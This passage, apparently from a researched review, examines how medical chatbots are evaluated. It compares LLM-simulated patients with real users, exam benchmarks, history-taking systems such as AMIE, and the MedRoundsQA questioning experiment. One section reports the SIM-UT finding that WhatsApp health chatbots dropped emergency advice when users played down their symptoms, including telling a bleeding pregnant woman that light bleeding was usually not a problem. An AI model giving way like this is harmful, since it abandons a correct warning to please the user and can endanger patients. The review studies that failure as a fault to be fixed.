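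### Why a simulated patient has an easier task

Bean and colleagues report the simulated patients' scores but not which symptoms they passed on, so any explanation of their advantage is partly inference. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had the entire scenario in its input every time it wrote a message. It could not lose interest or forget a detail, and its instructions prohibited inventing symptoms but did not require it to omit any.

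GPT-4o also could not truly follow the instruction to have no medical knowledge. When it received the scenarios directly, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so it could recognize which symptoms were important and which of a chatbot's suggestions fitted them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated searchers and pupils showed a similar "curse of knowledge". But the simulated patients scored only 60.7%, so GPT-4o cannot have used this knowledge freely. They may have lost some information because their messages were short, and they may have listed fewer conditions than a chatbot asked directly.

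An experiment outside medicine, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, supports the idea that simulated users disclose too much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 language models the same 165 customer service tasks. As in the Oxford trial, the people came from Prolific and played a part from written instructions. A typical human customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one would give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message. The AI agent serving them completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

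Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages in that experiment were short, compared with 29% of people's. Bean and colleagues asked for reasonably short messages in their simulation, which may have reduced this difference there. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations.

A simpler explanation for the uniformity is that the simulated patients had few sources of variation. *The Average Patient* (2026), which compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people, sets out a mathematical limit on how much simulated patients can differ. Their answers can vary only because of information in the descriptions they receive or randomness in the model's choice of words. A description that names one of four levels of severity carries at most two bits of information, enough to distinguish four kinds of patient. In the Oxford simulation, all ten patients in a combination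 had identical descriptions, so only randomness could make them differ. The human participants read the same text, but they also differed in their habits, knowledge and patience.

*The Average Patient* tests how well 17 models, including GPT-4o, simulate patients answering questionnaires about symptoms such as low mood and anxiety. The models described a typical case of an illness, which few real patients have. Real respondents with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated ones. On a depression questionnaire, people with fairly high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, since few patients have every symptom, but the models did so at most 4.5% of the time.

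One of its comparisons also bears on the objection that the Oxford participants were only pretending to be ill. Healthy students told to fake the effects of an injury answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total score. Every model gave that answer less than 0.4 times as often. People who were pretending therefore resembled real patients more closely than the models did, at least on a questionnaire, but this does not show that they would describe their symptoms to a chatbot as a real patient would.

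### Exam questions as a predictor

Medical exam questions were an even less realistic test, because each one supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Bean and colleagues took 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned relevant conditions from their scenarios from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. They compared each chatbot's score on the questions for a scenario with its users' results in that scenario, once for conditions and once for disposition. The chatbot's exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons (three chatbots, ten scenarios and two measures).

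Higher exam scores are unsurprising, since picking an answer from a list is easier than naming an illness unprompted. More seriously, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on a topic, where the usual pass mark is about 60%, while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. Some exam scores were also imprecise because they were based on few questions. Only six concerned tinnitus, so one wrong answer lowered that score by 17 points.

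### More lifelike simulated patients

The simulated patient in the Oxford study was basic, a 2024 model given a few lines of instructions. Its main faults were oversharing and too little diversity, which *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies as the most common problems in the field. Researchers have since tried to correct them.

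The most direct way to prevent oversharing is to limit how many facts the simulated patient reveals at once. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), the patient can reveal at most three facts per message, in vague or colloquial language, so the chatbot has to keep asking. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) makes the patient's descriptions less specific. Three doctors compared this simulator's replies with an earlier one's in 41 conversations. They found the new replies more realistic in 46.3% of cases and the old ones more realistic in 24.4%. Doctors who read complete conversations still noticed simulated patients suggesting their own diagnoses.

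Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, made simulated patients more varied by giving them medical histories based on real health records, different levels of health literacy, and attitudes ranging from cooperative to adversarial. They used these patients to test a program that helps to choose antidepressants. The program correctly identified 81.9% of the medical concepts mentioned by patients with proficient health literacy but only 47.6% of those mentioned by patients with limited literacy, a weakness that tests with a single standard patient would have missed.

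These improvements do not show that the simulated patients behave like real chatbot users. Shawon and colleagues had human annotators and a language model check whether the conversations matched the intended profiles. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judged whether a real patient could plausibly have written each message. Doctors can recognize an implausible reply this way, but they can't tell whether the patients are too forthcoming as a group when each one is plausible individually. Doctors also know how patients talk when questioned in a consultation, which may differ from what people type into an empty chat window.

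Other studies have used data from real people. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language models with people who play patients in medical training, and finds that the models produce similar clinical content but fewer hesitations and filler words. The simulator in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) takes the kinds of request, number of messages and types of follow-up from HealthChat-11K, the collection of real health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues assembled. This makes the overall pattern of conversations more realistic, but a language model still generates each patient's words.

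*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users directly with real chatbot users. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, 215 of them about general health, mental health or nutrition, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when told simply to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 659. The simulated users also revealed more about themselves, gave more praise and were easier for a chatbot to deal with. General health was among the subjects where their apparent knowledge differed most from real users'.

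Liu and colleagues included only conversations in which the user took at least four turns. Their comparison therefore leaves out the many people who stop after one reply, and these may be the hardest users to simulate.

UserLM, a model trained on real people's chatbot messages, was the simulator closest to real users overall. It had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the same collection as its training data. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, it scored only 62 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best simulator scored 76 and one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues think such specialized models struggle to follow complex role-playing instructions. A medical simulator would have to write like a layperson and also keep to a detailed case.

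Better instructions may not be enough either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test with 50 tasks and one model.

### The case for simulation and the case for human testing

Speed is the best argument for simulation. Bean and colleagues took almost eight weeks to collect their participants' answers, and a developer who changes a chatbot every few weeks could not repeat such a trial after every change. Payments to participants came to only about £2,900, although recruitment and the doctors' time would add to that. The Oxford trial used written cases and so put no patients at risk, which means safety is a stronger argument for simulation when the alternative is testing on people who are actually ill. Shawon and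 colleagues add that some groups of patients are difficult, slow or ethically complex to recruit.

Simulated users can also expose dangerous faults. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that organizations in India, Kenya and South Africa run on WhatsApp. Local experts who had examined samples of real conversations reviewed the simulated users until they seemed representative. The chatbots recognized emergencies at first but backed down when users minimized their symptoms. One told a woman who was bleeding 18 weeks into her pregnancy to seek urgent care, then agreed that light bleeding was usually not a problem.

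In the Kenyan tests, the chatbots maintained their emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios before the developers revised the instructions and the surrounding software, and in all nine afterward. Each round of simulation took a few hours, and Mittal and colleagues estimate that doing the same tests manually would have taken weeks or months. The two lead authors work for UserTrace, which develops the simulation method, so they have an interest in its success. But the faults are visible in the chatbots' replies regardless of who wrote the users' messages.

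Bean and colleagues argue that neither simulations nor exam questions can replace tests with people, and they want developers, policymakers and regulators to base their judgments of how well chatbots interact with patients on such tests. In the University of Oxford's press release, Adam Mahdi compares this to requiring clinical trials for new medicines. The trial showed that a standard simulation method gave false reassurance, and in later comparisons with real users, simulated users were too easy to deal with in other settings as well. The trial's evidence against simulation comes from only one simulator and ten scenarios, however, so it does not prove that a better simulator would fail too.

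A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a cooperative simulated patient who reports every symptom has a fault worth fixing, even if its developers do not know how often real users would encounter it. But they can learn little from good advice to that patient about how well the chatbot would advise someone who writes only "I have a pain in my tummy".

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Before relying on a medical simulator, a developer could check it against the Oxford dataset by giving it the same ten scenarios and seeing whether it leaves out the same symptoms as the participants did and ignores as many correct suggestions.

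## What happens when the chatbot asks the questions

Andrew Bean's remedy for missing symptoms is for chatbots to ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. The transcripts give this some support, since asking where the pain was or how the headache began could have drawn out facts missing from the gallstones and "terrible headache" messages. But the chatbot has to pick the right questions, and the user has to answer them and then act on the advice. Many participants left out a relevant condition even after the chatbot had named it.

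### Training users or redesigning chatbots

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Clive Flashman (2026) argues for starting with the public rather than the chatbot, by teaching people to use these tools. Flashman is chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, a British organization that ran workshops on AI and patient safety in October 2026. People at the workshops repeatedly said that patients now ask chatbots what they once asked Google, and also use them to prepare for appointments or criticize a treatment plan. Flashman concedes that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach people how to use commercial products. But patients will use them anyway, and Flashman cites the Oxford results as a reason to take the question seriously.

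It seems people could be taught to include some of what participants left out. In Ramesh and colleagues' think-aloud study, four older people already ran through the questions they remembered from past appointments. A short checklist (where is it, when did it start, how fast did it come on, how often does it happen) would have covered the main facts missing from both of those messages. It would work with any chatbot, without a company having to change its product.

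But a checklist can't include every question that depends on the suspected illness. A doctor who suspects gallstones may ask whether the skin has turned yellow, and one who suspects heart failure may ask whether the patient gets breathless lying flat. A patient would need some idea of the diagnosis to think of mentioning either. People would also have to remember their training when they fell ill, perhaps with a severe headache.

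Both remedies lead users to give a company more private information, either by learning to provide a full history or by answering the chatbot's questions. Privacy is another of Flashman's concerns. In 2016, NHS England closed Care.data, a program to link patients' records, after up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out. Flashman finds it strange that many of the same patients now paste symptoms, test results and medication lists into commercial chatbots, apparently without asking where the information goes.

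In the Patient Information Forum's open letter, *A UK Framework for Safer AI-Generated Health Information*, 115 health charities and organizations call for a UK-wide framework, which could place duties on developers as well as offer guidance to patients.

### Whether people answer a chatbot's questions

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that ask users for context. The Google researchers ran four studies with 163 people in the United States. They cite the Oxford findings and wanted to know whether people have the same trouble with their own health questions, so participants did not act out written cases.

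In the first study, ten people with symptoms they wanted to understand tried two versions of a chatbot. One answered immediately and then asked questions. The other had to ask four to ten questions before it answered. All ten people answered questions from the version that asked first, and nine answered questions from the other. Eight preferred the version that asked first. One participant contrasted the experience with "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give", the difficulty the Oxford participants faced.

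People answered the chatbot's follow-up questions much less often in the second study, where only one person in ten answered any of them. The researchers had revised the chatbot to handle a wider range of questions, and its replies were long, with no fixed place for the follow-up questions. The other participants moved to a related topic, asked for more detail or corrected the chatbot. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical: "They're just questions for me to ask myself". Yet people tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers. A developer who followed users' stated preferences could therefore end up with a chatbot whose questions few people answer.

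Sayres and colleagues responded by changing the layout as well as the chatbot. After trying two designs with 12 people, they put the current answer in a column on the right and kept only the questions in the main conversation. In the fourth study, 130 people used both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. Most shared their conversations afterwards.

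| | Questioning chatbot | Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First reply included a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| First reply included no question | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average length of conversations about symptoms | 4.96 turns | 3.29 turns |
| Average length of other conversations | 3.43 turns | 4.44 turns |

People using the questioning chatbot replied with clarifying details much more often than people using ordinary Gemini, who were more likely to ask it to elaborate, change the subject or stop. Conversations about symptoms were significantly longer with the questioning chatbot, while the difference for other topics could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that a chatbot can get laypeople to supply details they would not have volunteered.

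It is unclear whether those details led to better answers, because Sayres and colleagues did not check whether anyone identified the right illness or chose the right care. People rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but those comparing the two chatbots directly had no clear preference about which to use for a future question. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for checking whether people reached the right answer, since GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial were more inclined than the control group to recommend language models, although they had named relevant conditions less often.

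The new layout also makes the results harder to interpret. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of the layout and the chatbot's behavior. Although they describe the study as blinded, people could see that one chatbot had two columns. The study addresses the problem of getting users to disclose missing symptoms, but it did not test whether two people with the same illness would then get consistent advice, or whether they would adopt a correct suggestion.

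### A chatbot that questioned clinic patients

Google has also tested a history-taking chatbot on patients with real appointments, and this time the researchers checked the diagnoses. The chatbot, called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), questioned patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published the study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, in October 2026.

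AMIE is a Gemini model with detailed instructions and supporting software, but no extra medical training. During a conversation, it keeps a summary of the patient's account, a draft plan, and lists of possible diagnoses and missing information. It starts with basic details and the main complaint, then uses the two lists to choose its next questions. Before suggesting any illness, it summarizes the patient's account and invites corrections. That step might have helped in the Oxford trial's "curled up in pain" conversation, where the chatbot misstated how often the participant vomited. AMIE then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.

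The researchers began with Gemini 2.5 Pro but switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in 90% of its first replies in Sayres and colleagues' study. The same model can therefore behave like the Oxford chatbots or conduct a full medical interview, depending on how developers set it up.

Patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed or asked to end it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended their appointment.

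Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. It matched AMIE's first suggestion in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), and was among the first three in 73 (75%) and the first seven in 88 (90%). The reviewing physicians rarely faulted the questioning, judging the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one.

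Two further patients had to leave the study because AMIE's questions drew out concerns they had not reported, involving pregnancy or mental health, which the researchers had excluded. The clinic had recorded a different reason for each visit.

The AMIE study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better with the chatbot than they would have without it. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. Google titled its announcement *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but establishing such an improvement would require a comparison group.

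The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and each patient had to have a laptop or desktop computer. During the study, 1,452 urgent care visits were scheduled, and about 140 people agreed to take part.

The accuracy figures may also somewhat overstate how well AMIE did. The three doctors who determined the final diagnosis did not see AMIE's suggestions, but they relied on records written by doctors who often had. If AMIE's suggestions influenced a doctor's diagnosis, AMIE would receive credit for agreeing with it. A confirming test result would guard against this, but 52 of the 98 final diagnoses had none, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for those 52.

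No supervising physician had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though that is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Brodeur and colleagues describe three smaller interventions, in which a supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained when to seek emergency care, and corrected a mistake about the date of an operation. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (2026), reporting on the *Lancet* version, gives a higher count of one hallucination and five conversations to which clinical information was added. The questions about symptoms and the advice on emergency care are the most relevant to the Oxford trial, because doctors sometimes had to provide them even though this chatbot was designed to take histories. In the Oxford trial's "terrible headache" conversation, GPT-4o neither asked about warning signs nor explained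 when to call an ambulance.

According to Hits Radio, the researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, made a similar point, saying that a doctor had supervised every conversation and spoken to the patient afterwards.

AMIE addresses the problem of patients leaving out symptoms, but it is impossible to say how completely, because the Boston study had no equivalent of the Oxford researchers' written list of everything each participant knew. The study did not test whether AMIE's advice is consistent, since each patient had only one conversation. It avoided the problem of patients not using the chatbot's suggestions by sending AMIE's list directly to their doctors. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. Someone alone at home has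 no doctor to sort through the list and must decide whether to see one at all.

Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over a conversation whether its final list of possible diagnoses was right or wrong. This suggests that judging a chatbot by its confidence, as one Oxford participant did, would be unsafe even if the chatbot asked better questions.

A randomized trial in China did have a comparison group, although its patients were also about to see a doctor. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports results for 2,069 people in a trial of PreA, a chatbot that took histories and wrote reports for specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients and their caregivers also rated ease of communication with the specialist higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with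 3.44. But specialists in the control group received reports containing only the patient's age and sex, so the trial compared a chatbot's history with almost no history. Patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA, more than the consultation time it saved.

### Choosing the decisive questions

A chatbot can ask many sensible questions and still miss the most important one. Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MedRoundsQA* by turning 1,387 exam cases into conversations. They sorted the facts of each case into a record with 24 fields, such as the symptoms and their details. One language model, DeepSeek-Chat, played the patient and answered only from that record. Fifteen models, including DeepSeek-Chat, each played the doctor. The doctor started with a brief note about the case and had up to 20 turns to question the patient and reach a diagnosis.

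The researchers also gave each model the complete record, without any conversation. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| | Correct with the complete record | Correct after questioning the patient | Share of recorded information drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
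| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |

Every model did worse when it had to ask questions, by between 13 and 39 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the Oxford chatbots, lost more than half its accuracy despite instructions to take a history. The percentages are not comparable with the Oxford trial's, because many exam cases are obscure and the model had to give the one correct diagnosis. Still, they suggest that telling GPT-4o to ask questions would not have closed the gap.

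Obtaining more information did not reliably improve accuracy. Kimi-K2.5 obtained only 14% of the recorded information but was the most accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 30% and was among the less accurate. On average, at least 90% of the models' questions were relevant, but accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. Further questions mostly produced more of the same low-value information.

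The researchers examined why 943 consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed. A consultation could fall into more than one category. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat. In 40%, the model hedged or recommended general tests even after it had enough information to decide. The diagnosis was too broad in 13%, and 9% ended without a usable diagnosis.

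Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. Missing questions were involved in 28% of GPT-4o's failures. If those failures were typical and better questions had fixed all of that 28%, its accuracy would have risen from 31.6% to about 51%, still well below the 67.5% it achieved with the complete record.

The 40% figure probably overstates the danger of hedging for a patient. An exam requires one diagnosis, but a patient with a sudden headache gets good advice if the chatbot says it could be a migraine or a brain bleed and tells them to go to hospital now. Hedging is harmful when it leaves the patient with no idea what to do. GPT-5.2 had the opposite fault when headache histories were incomplete, often giving definite answers that the facts didn't support.

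Three resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. They correctly diagnosed an average of 48%, compared with 27% for five models, and took about seven turns instead of twelve. Doctors can therefore do considerably better than the models through the same text window. However, Mohamed and colleagues rate difficulty partly by how uncertain a group of language models is about a case. If they chose the 60 cases by that measure, the selection may have favored the doctors.

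The experiment also provides some evidence about inconsistent advice. The researchers kept the facts of each case fixed but varied the simulated patient's education, emotional state, occupation and command of English. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most. In one heart failure case, the model suggested digestive problems when the patient talked vaguely about eating too much salt. When the patient instead emphasized rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness and reached the right diagnosis. The mention of salt seems to have misled the model, much as the mention of a takeaway may have misled Command R+ in the gallstones conversation. Questions can bring out a missing fact, but the patient's opening words still influence which questions the chatbot asks.

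This result also bears on the dispute over whether to train users or redesign the chatbot. The models scored at most 7 or 8 points higher when patients spoke like the best-educated ones, but 13 to 39 points lower when the models had to ask for the facts. That favors redesign, but the comparison is rough because the simulated patients differed in how they expressed themselves, while a training course could also teach people which facts to volunteer.

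The simulated patient answered every time, which made it easier to question than a real one in that respect. In Sayres and colleagues' second study, nine out of ten people did not answer every time. *MedRoundsQA* also does not test the problem of unused suggestions, because no layperson had to act on a diagnosis.

### Whether the trial's chatbots are too old to matter

One objection to the Oxford study's results is that companies have since replaced the chatbots it tested. OpenAI raised this objection in early 2026, noting that it had phased out the GPT-4o model used in the trial. According to company data in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, ChatGPT was by then asking follow-up questions about six times as often as an earlier version.

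That is a real change in the behavior Bean wants to see, but the figure comes without a baseline. A sixfold increase could mean that the earlier version asked a question in 2% of conversations and the newer ones ask in 12%, or that the share rose from 15% to 90%. The figure also doesn't show whether the questions were decisive or whether users answered them, and the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues and Sayres and colleagues found that neither is guaranteed.

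The objection is stronger for advice about where to seek care. The Oxford chatbots often got this wrong even with the full scenario, so a model with better judgment could have given participants much better advice. For identifying conditions, a more knowledgeable model could have improved by only about five percentage points on the full scenarios, so almost all the room for improvement was in the conversation.

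Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users more. Their caution is reasonable, since the chatbots' exam scores did not predict users' results in the trial, but it does not show that newer chatbots fail in the same way. A current chatbot might ask, unprompted, how a headache started, and might state its advice so plainly that few people would miss it. The Google studies involved real users and models from 2025. They measured satisfaction and the quality of AMIE's diagnoses, but did not test whether laypeople could identify an illness and choose the right care on their own.

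Repeating the Oxford trial with current chatbots would answer the objection directly. Using the same ten scenarios and scoring rules would make the results comparable, though the researchers would need to check that the new models had not been trained on the published scenarios. They could test both remedies at once with four groups. Two groups would use a chatbot with its usual settings, and two would use one set up to take a medical history. In each pair, one group would first receive a short lesson on describing symptoms.

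With 600 responses in each group, as in the original trial, the researchers could compare 1,200 responses with questioning to 1,200 without it, and do the same for the lesson. A difference of about four percentage points would be statistically significant. They would also need a new control group, because search engines now show AI summaries more prominently than in 2024, and the websites that helped the original control group may no longer be the first thing people read.
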